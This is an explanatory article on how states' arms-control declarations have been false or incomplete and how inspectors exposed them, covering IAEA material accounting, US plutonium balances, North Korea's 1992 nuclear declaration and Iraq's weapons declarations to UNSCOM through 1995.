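# False and incomplete national declarations in arms control and how they were exposed

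## What do states declare, and how can a declaration be wrong?

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal account, required by an agreement, of its weapons, materials, sites or activities. Many of the major agreements of the past half-century begin with a declaration, which inspectors from an international body or the other party then check. Governments must report things they may badly want to keep secret, and some have not done so. The best documented failures concern North Korea, Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria, and the Soviet Union and its successor, Russia. In 2002, however, other governments judged an Iraqi declaration false, and it turned out to be more accurate than their own assessments.

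Inspectors start from a state's own declaration because no inspectorate has the staff to search a whole country, and few have the right to. The declaration gives them a finite list to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which verifies nuclear declarations, describes them in its guidance as the basis of its verification work. The agency uses a state's first report to build a single inventory of the nuclear material in the country, then updates it from later reports and its own findings. This gives inspectors a definite record to test at each inspection.

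The list also has legal consequences. States may lawfully own uranium, so a tonne of it in a warehouse proves very little by itself. But if the government has submitted an inventory that omits the warehouse, the same tonne is evidence of a breach, and inspectors need not show what anyone meant to do with it. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022 edition) defines "undeclared nuclear material" by the duty to declare it, whatever its intended use. In an August 1991 resolution, the UN Security Council likewise treated the incompleteness of Iraq's first notifications as a material breach in its own right, alongside the concealment of activities. The wire report *UN Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs* (1991) prints the resolution in full.

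### Four duties to declare

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of records, reports and inspections for nuclear material. The IAEA's template for safeguards agreements, INFCIRC/153, requires each state to submit an initial report on all nuclear material subject to safeguards. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and must show the stock on the last day of that month. The state also supplies design information on its facilities. It then reports inventory changes to the IAEA monthly and submits a new material balance after every physical stocktaking.

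In April 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* gave it 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of all its chemical and biological weapons, ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, and nuclear-weapon-usable material, along with the related plants and laboratories. Inspections were to cover the sites Iraq declared and any others that a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) chose to name, so the Council had allowed for an incomplete list from the outset. A resolution in August then demanded "full, final and complete disclosure", which became the title of the long declarations Iraq had to write for the inspectors.

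The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) reaches back further in time. *Article III*, published by the OPCW, the organisation that verifies the convention, gives each new member 30 days to declare whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, their precise location, total quantity and detailed inventory. The member must also report every transfer or receipt of such weapons since 1 January 1946, every production facility it has had since that date, and the laboratories and test sites used primarily to develop chemical weapons. A government joining in the 1990s therefore had to declare about half a century of activity, including activity under earlier governments.

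The fourth duty, under the INF Treaty of 1987, was mutual. The treaty banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and its *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987) listed each side's holdings as of 1 November 1987. The United States declared 689 intermediate-range and 178 shorter-range missiles, and the Soviet Union declared 826 and 926. The memorandum also gave details that the two governments had hidden from each other for decades. Its entry for the Soviet base at Postavy gives the coordinates to the second of arc and lists nine SS-20 missiles and nine launchers. Its entry for the Dutch base at Woensdrecht lists zero missiles. Inspectors could test both claims. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) to the Senate described the memorandum as an integral part of the treaty.

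A well-meaning state could fail some of these duties more easily than others, because a file on a 1951 shipment of mustard gas is easier to lose than an SS-20 missile.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration should be correct, meaning that what it says is true, and complete, meaning that it includes everything it should. The IAEA (2013) holds that it has both the right and the obligation to verify both. Checking correctness supports the conclusion that nobody has diverted declared material, and checking completeness that the state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

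For about twenty years, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the material that states had chosen to list. Then in 1991 they found a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, a country under safeguards, which made the limits of this approach obvious. In 1995, the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should also be used to verify that declarations are complete, according to a timeline from the U.S. Department of Energy (2021).

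Verifying that a declaration is complete is much harder than verifying that it is correct, and more inspectors would not change that. Suppose a state declares 100 containers of plutonium and ten of them are empty. An inspector who opens 20 at random will find at least one empty container about nine times in ten, and she can raise those odds as far as she likes by opening more. Suppose instead that all 100 are full and the state keeps another ten in a shed that appears on no list. Her sample can never include the shed, because she draws it from the declaration. To find the shed, she needs some other source of information or a search of the whole country. Although one such find would refute the declaration, she could not prove it complete by searching any number of sheds and finding them empty.

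The rules on access add to the difficulty. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors on routine visits may enter only agreed "strategic points". While checking the initial report, they may go wherever that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. To look elsewhere, the agency must request a special inspection, which it may do when it finds the state's information inadequate. It must then consult the state and obtain its agreement. The Board can call on a reluctant government to act without delay, but it cannot force entry. Iraq in 1991 had to grant "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", but inspectors still had to work out where to look.

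In its glossary, the IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is not possible and promises "credible" assurance. Its annual conclusions distinguish between whether declared material remained in peaceful use and whether a state has undeclared material. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reported the results for the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, which widens the agency's access. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material.

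### Four ways of being wrong

An inspector can find a discrepancy without knowing what caused it. One possible cause is a deliberate falsehood. Officials may declare that they destroyed weapons that are still in storage, or give an innocent purpose for a suspicious purchase, as Iraq did with its imports of bacterial growth media. Such statements are incorrect, and they make a specific claim that someone can disprove.

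A state can also deliberately leave something out of a declaration in which every line may be true. An omission is harder to detect than a false entry because there is no entry to check. It is also easier to explain away, since the government can call it an oversight and file a supplement. The rules rightly allow supplements (INFCIRC/153 lets states correct their material balance reports later), so a late correction is weak evidence of bad faith by itself.

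Some declarations are wrong because of oversights, not lies. Clerks lose files, measuring instruments drift out of calibration, and after a factory closes, the people who knew where the drums went retire or die.

Other disputes concern what a state had to declare. The CWC lets a member omit chemical weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 and that remain buried, or that it dumped at sea before 1985. It requires members to declare sites that served "primarily" to develop chemical weapons, which leaves room for argument over a laboratory that also did other work. Nuclear safeguards do not apply to material in mining or ore processing. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use such as submarine propulsion, provided that it informs the IAEA and makes an arrangement with it. INFCIRC/153 provides for an arbitral tribunal to settle disagreements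 over interpretation. The Security Council dealt with one such argument in an August 1991 resolution that required Iraq to disclose all its nuclear programmes, "including any which it claims" had nothing to do with weapons-usable material.

### The material balance

Honest error is easiest to see where the declared thing is a bulk material, such as plutonium or a nerve agent precursor, which people weigh and sample rather than count. Inspectors test such declarations with a material balance, an account in which what a state made or acquired must equal what it used, lost, destroyed and still holds. INFCIRC/153 lists the entries, which reduce to one line:

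MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X the additions, Y the removals, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The bracket gives the book inventory, the amount that should be there. If the shipper and receiver recorded different weights for a consignment, the accountant first adjusts the book inventory. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", the part of the book inventory not found in the physical inventory. The term describes the records and does not mean that the material still exists somewhere.

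Each quantity in the formula is measured with some error, and the errors accumulate. Suppose a plant receives 1,000 kg of plutonium in a year and ships out 1,000 kg, measuring each total with a standard error of 5 kg. If the errors are independent, their combined standard error is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 kg. A remainder of 7 kg in either direction would then be unremarkable, even if no plutonium had been stolen or hidden. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy alongside any figure for MUF. A remainder well outside those limits needs an explanation.

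A small MUF doesn't prove that a declaration is honest either. Someone could remove a few kilograms a year from that plant, and the loss would be too small to distinguish from measurement error. A plant that never measures its waste, and records whatever is missing as waste, will always report a MUF of zero. Material that the state makes in an undeclared facility never enters the accounts, so it doesn't affect the MUF.

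### Two tonnes of American plutonium

The United States has published plutonium accounts of this kind for its own weapons complex for the sake of openness. No treaty required them, so they are not strictly declarations, but they show what an account looks like when a government has little obvious reason to falsify the total. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) yields the following sum, starting from zero in 1944.

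| Entry | Metric tons |
|---|---|
| Produced and acquired (X) | 111.7 |
| Removed through tests, waste, decay, fission and transfers (Y) | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Book inventory | 97.8 |
| Inventory held in September 2009 (PE) | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference (MUF) | 2.4 |

American accountants have called material unaccounted for (MUF) "inventory difference" since 1978. A difference of 2.4 tonnes is very large by the standards of a weapons programme, and if a distrusted state reported it, it would look like a hidden arsenal.

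The U.S. Department of Energy's earlier history of the programme, which covered the years to 1994, put the difference at 2.8 tonnes. The department's chapter on removals, *Plutonium Removals*, attributes the difference to causes such as plutonium stuck in pipes and equipment, waste too mixed to measure well, spills, and rounding and recording mistakes. The pattern supports this explanation. About 68 per cent of the difference arose before the late 1960s, when instruments and reactor calculations were cruder, and the sites that handled the most plutonium had the largest differences. The department still would not rule out theft on those grounds alone, and says that it and its contractors investigated every difference.

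Better evidence came when the plants closed. Workers cleaning out Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that handled plutonium for weapons, recovered about 0.3 tonnes of missing plutonium, and another 0.1 tonnes turned up at the Hanford site in Washington State. These recoveries reduced the missing total from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes. Rocky Flats had also recorded 332.5 kg of plutonium in the waste it generated between 1954 and 1970 and later sent to Idaho for burial. A review of old waste shipments more than tripled that figure, to 1,101.2 kg. The original figure was too low because nobody at the time could properly measure the contents of a waste drum. The correction would explain most of the 0.9 tonnes still missing from the Rocky Flats account.

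Waste is the weakest part of the calculation. The official estimate of plutonium in waste rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes between the two reports, mostly because the department reclassified residues as waste but partly because it revised old figures. *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, a paper from the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, gives a preliminary estimate, based on waste data, of about 12.7 tonnes discarded by 2009. Using that figure instead of the department's 7.8 tonnes changes the remainder from plus 2.4 tonnes to minus 2.5, which would mean that the vaults hold more plutonium than the country ever had available to put there. The result is rough because the two counts may not cover quite the same waste, but revising this one badly measured entry is enough to change the sign of the remainder.

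The innocent explanation for the 2.4 tonnes is probably right, though it relies largely on assurances from the department that kept the records. Those records also have acknowledged gaps. The 1996 history left out both plutonium sent to foreign governments under military agreements and losses by the Department of Defense, because this information was still classified.

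## What did North Korea leave out of its 1992 nuclear declaration, and how did chemical analysis reveal it?

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only on 10 April 1992. The government submitted its initial report on 4 May, nearly four weeks before the deadline. The following week, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, toured Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 km north of Pyongyang.

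The government admitted that it had made a little plutonium, far less than the kilograms needed for even a crude bomb. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and it must be chemically extracted from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing, before it can be used in a weapon. According to the North Korean account, as set out in Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), operators took a few damaged fuel rods out of the small reactor at Yongbyon and reprocessed them in a single campaign in the spring of 1990. By that account, the rods held about 130 grams of plutonium, and the operators recovered about 90 grams, which most sources round up to 100, and lost the rest in waste and equipment.

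The building North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory was 180 metres long and six storeys high, which was large for the small amount of plutonium it had declared. Albright calculated that this plutonium would have come from about 70 short fuel rods. Blix said that if the plant were complete, the IAEA would call it a reprocessing plant. North Korean officials said they had gone straight from laboratory experiments to an industrial plant, as they often did in other industries. Western officials thought this possible, though some suspected a hidden pilot plant.

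### Dating plutonium from a wipe

IAEA inspectors took samples of the separated plutonium and the waste. They also wiped surfaces inside and around the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle purified plutonium. This swipe sampling was new to safeguards. The agency had adopted it for its work in Iraq after the Gulf War, and laboratories could detect a few femtograms of plutonium (a femtogram is a millionth of a billionth of a gram). North Korea allowed the swipes although no rule yet obliged it to. An IAEA official who worked on the case says it did so because it did not know what the agency could learn from a swipe. He gives this explanation in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations that PNNL, a US national laboratory, recorded about the events that led to the Additional Protocol.

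The swipes allowed the laboratories to work out when someone had purified the plutonium. Purification strips out almost all the americium. From that day on, one plutonium isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and each atom that decays leaves one atom of americium behind. Americium-241 decays too, but so slowly that over a few years the loss is negligible. If R is the ratio of americium-241 atoms to plutonium-241 atoms in the sample, the original stock of plutonium-241 was 1 + R times what is left. The time since separation is therefore

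t = ln(1 + R) / λ

where λ is ln 2 divided by the half-life, or about 0.048 per year.

To illustrate with invented readings, suppose a laboratory analysed several swipes in mid-1992. Plutonium purified one year earlier would give an R of about 0.05, two years earlier about 0.10, and three years earlier about 0.16. If North Korea had run only one campaign, in the spring of 1990, every swipe should have given an R slightly above 0.10. Albright reports that the real measurements pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

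These dates are not exact. Albright's calculation uses an older estimate of the half-life, 13.2 years, which makes each sample look about 8 per cent younger. For a three-year-old sample the difference is about three months, too little to make three campaigns look like one. Mixing plutonium of different ages could cause a larger error. A swipe that picked up equal amounts of plutonium-241 from 1989 and 1991 would appear to date from 1990. But because mixing averages the dates, it could not produce a 1991 reading unless some of the plutonium dated from 1991 or later.

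The more serious objection is that the operators had washed the insides of the glove boxes with solvents, which in theory could have removed more americium than plutonium, or the reverse, and so shifted the apparent date either way. The IAEA also tested samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents. These showed the same kind of inconsistency, and the agency was confident that North Korea had run more campaigns than it had declared.

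### Waste that did not match the product

Two other findings came from the mix of plutonium isotopes. Reprocessing separates plutonium from other elements but does not separate its isotopes from one another. If all the plutonium had come from one batch of dissolved fuel, the product, the residue in the glove boxes and the traces in the waste should have had the same isotopic composition. But the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the product. The IAEA official remembers Blix saying that "there are two gloves and they don't fit". The obvious inference was that the operators had also processed other fuel.

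The isotopes also show how heavily the fuel was irradiated, because the share of plutonium-240 grows the longer fuel stays in a reactor. The IAEA calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed. More heavily irradiated fuel contains more plutonium per tonne, so this too suggested that the declared total was too low.

North Korea offered an explanation for each discrepancy. It said it had separated a few grams of plutonium from research reactor fuel in 1975, and that the old waste had become mixed with the new. Its officials had already told the IAEA in May about the 1975 work, two months before the discrepancies began to appear. As for the irradiation, it said the agency had failed to allow for uneven conditions in the reactor, where the control rod pattern had reduced the flow of neutrons on one side of the core.

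Some American and IAEA officials conceded that this history of the reactor, if true, could explain a few of the inconsistencies. But old waste in a tank does not account for the measurements in the glove boxes, at the other end of the process. North Korea also produced few operating records to support its account, though an honest operator would normally have them.

### The building with a missing storey

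Reprocessing more fuel produces more radioactive waste, which has to be stored somewhere. In the autumn of 1992, other governments began giving the IAEA information about two undeclared sites at Yongbyon, both of which American satellites had photographed over many years.

One undeclared site was outdoors, near the research reactor. Early photographs show a concrete structure with a distinctive pattern of round and square holes, which resembled the waste stores at other Soviet-supplied research reactors, including one in Iraq. Later photographs show it covered by earth and landscaping. North Korea had declared a waste site nearby, but that site was new and barely used, although the research reactor had been running since the 1970s.

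The other site was a building 50 metres long, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early photographs showed two storeys, but later ones showed only one because someone had banked earth around the lower floor. The photographs also showed two trenches between the building and the laboratory, as if for pipes.

Inspectors had already visited this building on 14 September 1992, using North Korea's standing invitation to see any site in the country. They found a one-storey structure under military control and saw no sign of a basement, but they had brought no equipment that could detect one. When the IAEA asked to return and take samples from below the floor, North Korea withdrew its invitation.

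The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces the letters that followed. North Korea argued that both sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work, and that the agency should not use information from a third party. It called the intelligence a fabrication by the United States, with which it was still formally in a state of hostilities. It said that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts by the United States" and open one base after another to its enemies. Blix replied that a site's military character "in no way immunizes" it from inspection. He said the agency could not ignore what it knew about the two sites, because its own samples had cast doubt on North Korea's initial report.

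The inspectors' suspicion began with samples they had taken themselves, in North Korea and with its consent, before the photographs arrived. They used the photographs mainly to decide where to look next. North Korea's objection to the photographs was reasonable in principle, because a hostile government can choose which ones to hand over and can misread them, as the later false alarm at Kumchang-ri showed. But if the Americans had invented the basement, inspectors could have disproved the claim with an hour under the floor.

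### The special inspection and the finding of April 1993

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, asking for records that would explain the inconsistencies and for access to the two sites. Governments had been reluctant to see the agency use special inspections because they marked a country as a suspect. The Board of Governors looked at the satellite images, and on 25 February it declared the access "essential and urgent" and told Blix to report back within a month.

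North Korea first replied that it could not consider receiving inspectors while the United States and South Korea were holding a joint military exercise. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its agreement for refusing access, and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Board also found that the IAEA therefore could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons, but it did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium.

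In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. In June the government suspended its withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect, but the inspection never happened. According to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), the IAEA offered to discuss arrangements that would protect any military secrets at the two sites. North Korea let inspectors in that summer to service cameras and other equipment, but not to complete their inspections. When it finally agreed to consultations, its atomic energy minister wrote that they would mainly concern "the Agency's injustice".

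### Grams or kilograms?

The chemical evidence did not show how much plutonium North Korea had separated. A swipe sample can show that someone purified plutonium in 1989, but the residue in a glove box looks much the same whether a few grams or several kilograms passed through. In January 1993 the IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

IAEA inspectors considered two scenarios, either of which would make the declaration false. North Korea might have reprocessed more research reactor fuel than it admitted, which would have yielded a few tens of grams of plutonium at most. Or it might have taken many more rods out of the small power reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms, possibly enough for a bomb.

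Outside estimates focused on the second. In December 1993 the US defence secretary, Les Aspin, said that North Korea had shut down the reactor for 100 days in 1989, long enough to remove some fuel. Another American official later told Albright that the shutdown had lasted closer to 70 days. Albright compared the reactor with similar British ones and concluded that the operators could have unloaded at least half the core in that time, or 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel. The isotopes in the IAEA's samples implied about 0.285 kg of plutonium per tonne. That gives 7 to 14 kg in the fuel, and 6 to 13 kg after a 10 per cent loss in reprocessing.

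| Assumption | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|
| North Korea's declaration is accurate | about 0.09 kg |
| It also reprocessed undeclared research reactor fuel | at most a few tens of grams more |
| It reprocessed half of the power reactor's core from 1989 | about 6 kg |
| It reprocessed the whole core from 1989 | about 13 kg |

Albright's upper figures agree with the CIA's view, leaked earlier in 1993, that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two weapons. They are estimates of what North Korea could have done. Nobody outside the country had measured the missing plutonium or knew how many unloading machines the reactor had in 1989. Albright warned that the estimates might be too high because no analyst wanted to be the one who had guessed too low. The top of his range is more than a hundred times the declared amount, and nobody could tell from the 1992 evidence where in the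 range the true amount lay.

### The evidence in the reactor core

The fuel still inside the reactor could have narrowed the range considerably. North Korea insisted that nearly all of it was the original load, in use since 1986. If so, most rods should have shown eight years of irradiation, rather than the roughly five expected if the operators had replaced the core in 1989.

Inspectors could reconstruct this history only from rods whose positions in the core were known, because fuel near the centre receives several times as much irradiation as fuel at the edge. A lightly irradiated rod might be a replacement, or it might have spent eight years near the edge. The IAEA therefore wanted to set aside a few hundred of the roughly 7,700 rods, each from a known position, and measure them later.

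In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without the safeguards measures that the IAEA had requested. It let inspectors watch the rest of the operation but not select rods. It offered to let them take samples from the cooling pond afterwards, but the inspectors refused because by then no one would be able to tell which part of the core a rod had come from. The operators had said the job would take two months, but with a second unloading machine and round-the-clock shifts, they removed almost half of the fuel by 27 May. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

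North Korea refused to set aside a few hundred labelled rods when it refuelled the reactor, even though they would have supported its account if that account was true. An operator may have good reasons to refuel a reactor after eight years, but those reasons don't explain the refusal. The refusal is strong evidence that North Korea had something to hide, though it doesn't show how much.

Later that year the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in return for two power reactors of a different type. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, but they did not resolve the questions about the initial report. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the key issues. In 2000 the agency estimated that it would need three to four years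 to verify the report, and North Korea declined even to discuss a programme for doing so.

The freeze collapsed at the end of 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. That October it announced that it had reprocessed the 8,000 stored fuel rods, and in 2006 it announced its first nuclear test. By then the plutonium missing from the 1992 declaration mattered much less, because the fuel unloaded in 1994 contained about 25 kg of plutonium by Albright's estimate. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) still concluded that North Korea had recovered more plutonium than it declared, without giving a quantity.

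### The 2008 declaration and the enrichment plants

North Korea made another declaration in 2008, during six-party talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The IAEA did not take part in those talks. Its inspectors had returned to Yongbyon in 2007 to monitor a new freeze, but the arrangement did not include accounting for nuclear material or verifying it. The agency therefore had no mandate to check the new declaration as it had checked the 1992 one.

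North Korea also handed over operating records from Yongbyon to support its account of its plutonium, and American analysts reportedly found traces of enriched uranium on them. The traces would be evidence of a different programme, but much weaker evidence than the 1992 swipe samples. The finding comes from press reports about an American analysis, and particles can travel on imported equipment or clothes, so they do not prove that North Korea had enriched uranium itself. Carlson (2020) writes in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* that negotiators had expected the freeze to lead to a complete declaration of all nuclear programmes, but that it never did. In April 2009 North Korea again sent the inspectors away.

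In November 2010, North Korea itself settled the question of whether it had an enrichment programme. Its officials showed visitors, including the American scientist Siegfried Hecker, a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, the linked groups through which uranium passes as it is enriched. They said that construction had begun in April 2009 and that the plant was already running. Engineers had probably practised somewhere else first, because nineteen months is very little time to build and start a plant of that size. The IAEA could not confirm that the plant worked, but it had other evidence of earlier undeclared activity. It judged that uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, had very likely reached Libya from North Korea in 2001. That would mean North Korea had an undeclared plant for making the gas while its safeguards agreement was still in force.

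The programme has grown a great deal since then. Euronews (2026) reported in April that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current director general, saw a "very serious increase" in North Korea's capacity to make nuclear weapons and cited an estimate of a few dozen warheads. By September the agency had identified an additional enrichment plant at Yongbyon, in a building that Financial News (2026) said could hold up to 28 cascades. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) drew on the same IAEA report and noted expanded enrichment at Kangson, near Pyongyang. It listed the small reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory, the two facilities at issue in 1992, as still operating.

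In November 2026 Grossi told the Board that the original Yongbyon enrichment plant was being extended again. He said builders had started in mid-September and the extension was "externally complete" by late October, according to the Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The agency cannot say more about the inside because it has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and follows the work through satellite images and open sources.

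## How did Iraq's declarations to UN inspectors come apart between 1991 and 1998?

The inspectors who entered Iraq in 1991 had far wider powers than the IAEA would have in North Korea, because Iraq had accepted those powers as a condition of the Gulf War ceasefire. The IAEA handled nuclear matters, and UNSCOM handled chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In its first nuclear declarations, in April 1991, Iraq denied having any weapon-usable nuclear material, then listed the highly enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA already had under safeguards. It did not mention its uranium enrichment projects.

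An Iraqi engineer who had defected told American officials about the largest of these, which used electromagnets. A magnetic field bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and at a given energy the radius of an atom's path varies with the square root of its mass, so uranium-238 follows a path about 0.6 per cent wider than uranium-235. If the radius is one metre, the two isotopes land just over a centimetre apart after half a turn, and operators can collect them separately. The United States had used the method in the 1940s but dropped it because it consumed so much electricity, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it.

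The magnets were several metres across and hard to hide. In late June, satellite images led IAEA inspectors to a barracks at Abu Ghraib, but Iraq kept them out for three days and moved the equipment. On 28 June a team arrived without warning at a military site near Fallujah. While guards held them at the gate, inspectors photographed loaded trucks driving away, and soldiers fired into the air. In early July Iraq admitted the electromagnetic programme and other enrichment work. It denied designing a bomb until September, when inspectors found papers on the design in Baghdad and spent four days in a car park refusing to give them back.

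The defector had told the Americans what to look for, and satellite images showed where it was. Iraq could have dismissed that evidence as a foreign fabrication, as North Korea later did with the pictures of Yongbyon, but it could not dismiss the inspectors' own photographs that way.

### Destruction without witnesses

In April 1991, Iraq decided to keep two-thirds of its operational long-range missiles. Within a few months it changed its mind and secretly destroyed them, along with chemical and biological weapons, although Resolution 687 required destruction under international supervision. It admitted destroying the missiles and chemical weapons only in March 1992, and did not mention the biological weapons until 1995.

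Three senior Iraqi officials later defended the decision before members of the Security Council. In *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*, Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi (1998) said that Iraq had kept the missiles because its existence was under threat, and that destroying them before inspectors arrived had seemed the best option at the time. They conceded that it had turned out badly for Iraq.

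Inspectors could reconstruct part of what had happened to the 819 missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. The supplier gave UNSCOM delivery data and engine serial numbers. Iraq said it had used 8 missiles before 1980, fired 516 in the war with Iran, used 69 in tests and fired 93 in the Gulf War. UNSCOM watched another 48 being destroyed, which left 85 that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret. Inspectors dug up the remains and identified engines from 83 of them. The missile annex to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999) therefore treats 817 of the 819 as accounted for.

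This took more than six years, and it worked because a destroyed rocket engine leaves identifiable metal, unlike most of the other things Iraq destroyed. Iraq said it had disposed of more than 500 tonnes of missile propellant, but gave UNSCOM no inventory. It also said that workers had treated thousands of litres of bacterial agents with chemicals, poured the liquid into a plant's septic tank and eventually dumped it at the site. The order had supposedly been given orally in May or June 1991, and no Iraqi official could remember the date. Soil samples might show that some agent had gone into the ground there, but not how much.

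To make its false accounts balance, Iraq also overstated the number of missiles it had secretly destroyed. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89, but UNSCOM's October 1995 report to the UN Security Council put the true figure at 83 (Iraq later settled on 85). The inflated figure seems to have concealed undeclared tests and Iraq's efforts to build missiles of its own.

Iraq also changed its account of several imported launchers. It first said that it had lost them in the war with Iran, then that it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991. UNSCOM checked its aerial photographs of the sites and saw no sign of destruction at that time. In August 1997 Iraq moved the date to October 1991. When UNSCOM asked why Iraq had kept the launchers until then, Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, ordered his experts not to discuss it.

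After episodes like these, inspectors had no good way to recognise a truthful statement about 1991, because it came from the same officials as the false ones and lacked the same paperwork.

### Al Hakam and the missing growth media

Until July 1995 Iraq denied ever having a biological weapons programme. It admitted only to a small defensive research project, in which ten people had written ten papers before it ended in 1990. It claimed that Al Hakam, a large site with fermenters, made animal feed from single-celled organisms.

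Some inspectors believed Iraq's account. In April 1994 a team of 21 visited 30 biological sites, including al Hakam. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Perry Robinson, 2007) summarises what happened next from a book by Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official. According to Trevan, the team's internal report concluded that al Hakam could not make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, the barriers that keep dangerous organisms away from workers and the surroundings. It also said that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological activities, apart from technical oversights. Other inspectors on the team, and UNSCOM's own analysts, were furious.

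The team visited the right site with full access but misjudged it, partly because they had assumed that Iraq would not make anthrax in a building that a careful Western engineer would have rejected. Iraq had also cleaned the site, and its officials said in 1998 that they had removed every sign of weapons production there.

UNSCOM corrected the mistake mainly by studying purchases. In the autumn of 1994 its analysts reviewed everything they had and tried to account for the equipment and growth media (nutrient mixtures for growing bacteria) that Iraq had acquired. *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, which the Federation of American Scientists compiled from UN reports, describes how the review led analysts back to al Hakam. Inspectors then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, and in February 1995 UNSCOM told Iraq it had concluded that al Hakam was a weapons plant.

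Iraq acknowledged importing nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988 and said it was for hospital laboratories. But by Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 0.2 tonnes a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted almost two centuries, although the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. The following balance is based on the import, storage and hospital figures in UNSCOM (1995).

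| Entry | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 | 39 |
| Still in storage, under UNSCOM monitoring | −22 |
| Unaccounted for | 17 |
| Most that hospitals could have used from 1988 to 1994 | −1.4 |
| Remainder that hospital use cannot explain | 15.6 |

The fourth line is generous to Iraq, because it assumes that hospitals used nothing but this shipment for seven years.

Iraq said it had sent the 17 tonnes of growth media to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the distribution records, after the Gulf War. None had gone to hospitals in areas without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had tried to resupply the looted hospitals, although plenty of the same media was in storage in good condition.

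Hospitals buy growth media in packs of up to a kilogram because it spoils soon after opening, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. It lacked the types hospitals used most and included types suited to growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990 and had found more large packages in Iraq.

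To support the hospital story, Iraq produced documents showing that a Ministry of Health store had received the media and passed some of it on. It later admitted that officials had "recreated" these papers and said the originals were lost.

The 17 tonnes of missing growth media could not prove that Iraq had made weapons, because they could in principle have rotted in a warehouse. But UNSCOM had other evidence. Iraq had bought a spray dryer able to produce particles of one to ten micrometres, a size that spreads germs well through the air but is no use for the pesticide project Iraq claimed. A supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq denied. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for a fermenter at al Hakam. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these items, and used some of them, to make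 biological weapons.

### The half-confession of July 1995

On 1 July 1995, Iraqi officials told Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, that Iraq had run an offensive biological programme and made large quantities of two agents at al Hakam. They denied having put the agents into bombs or missiles.

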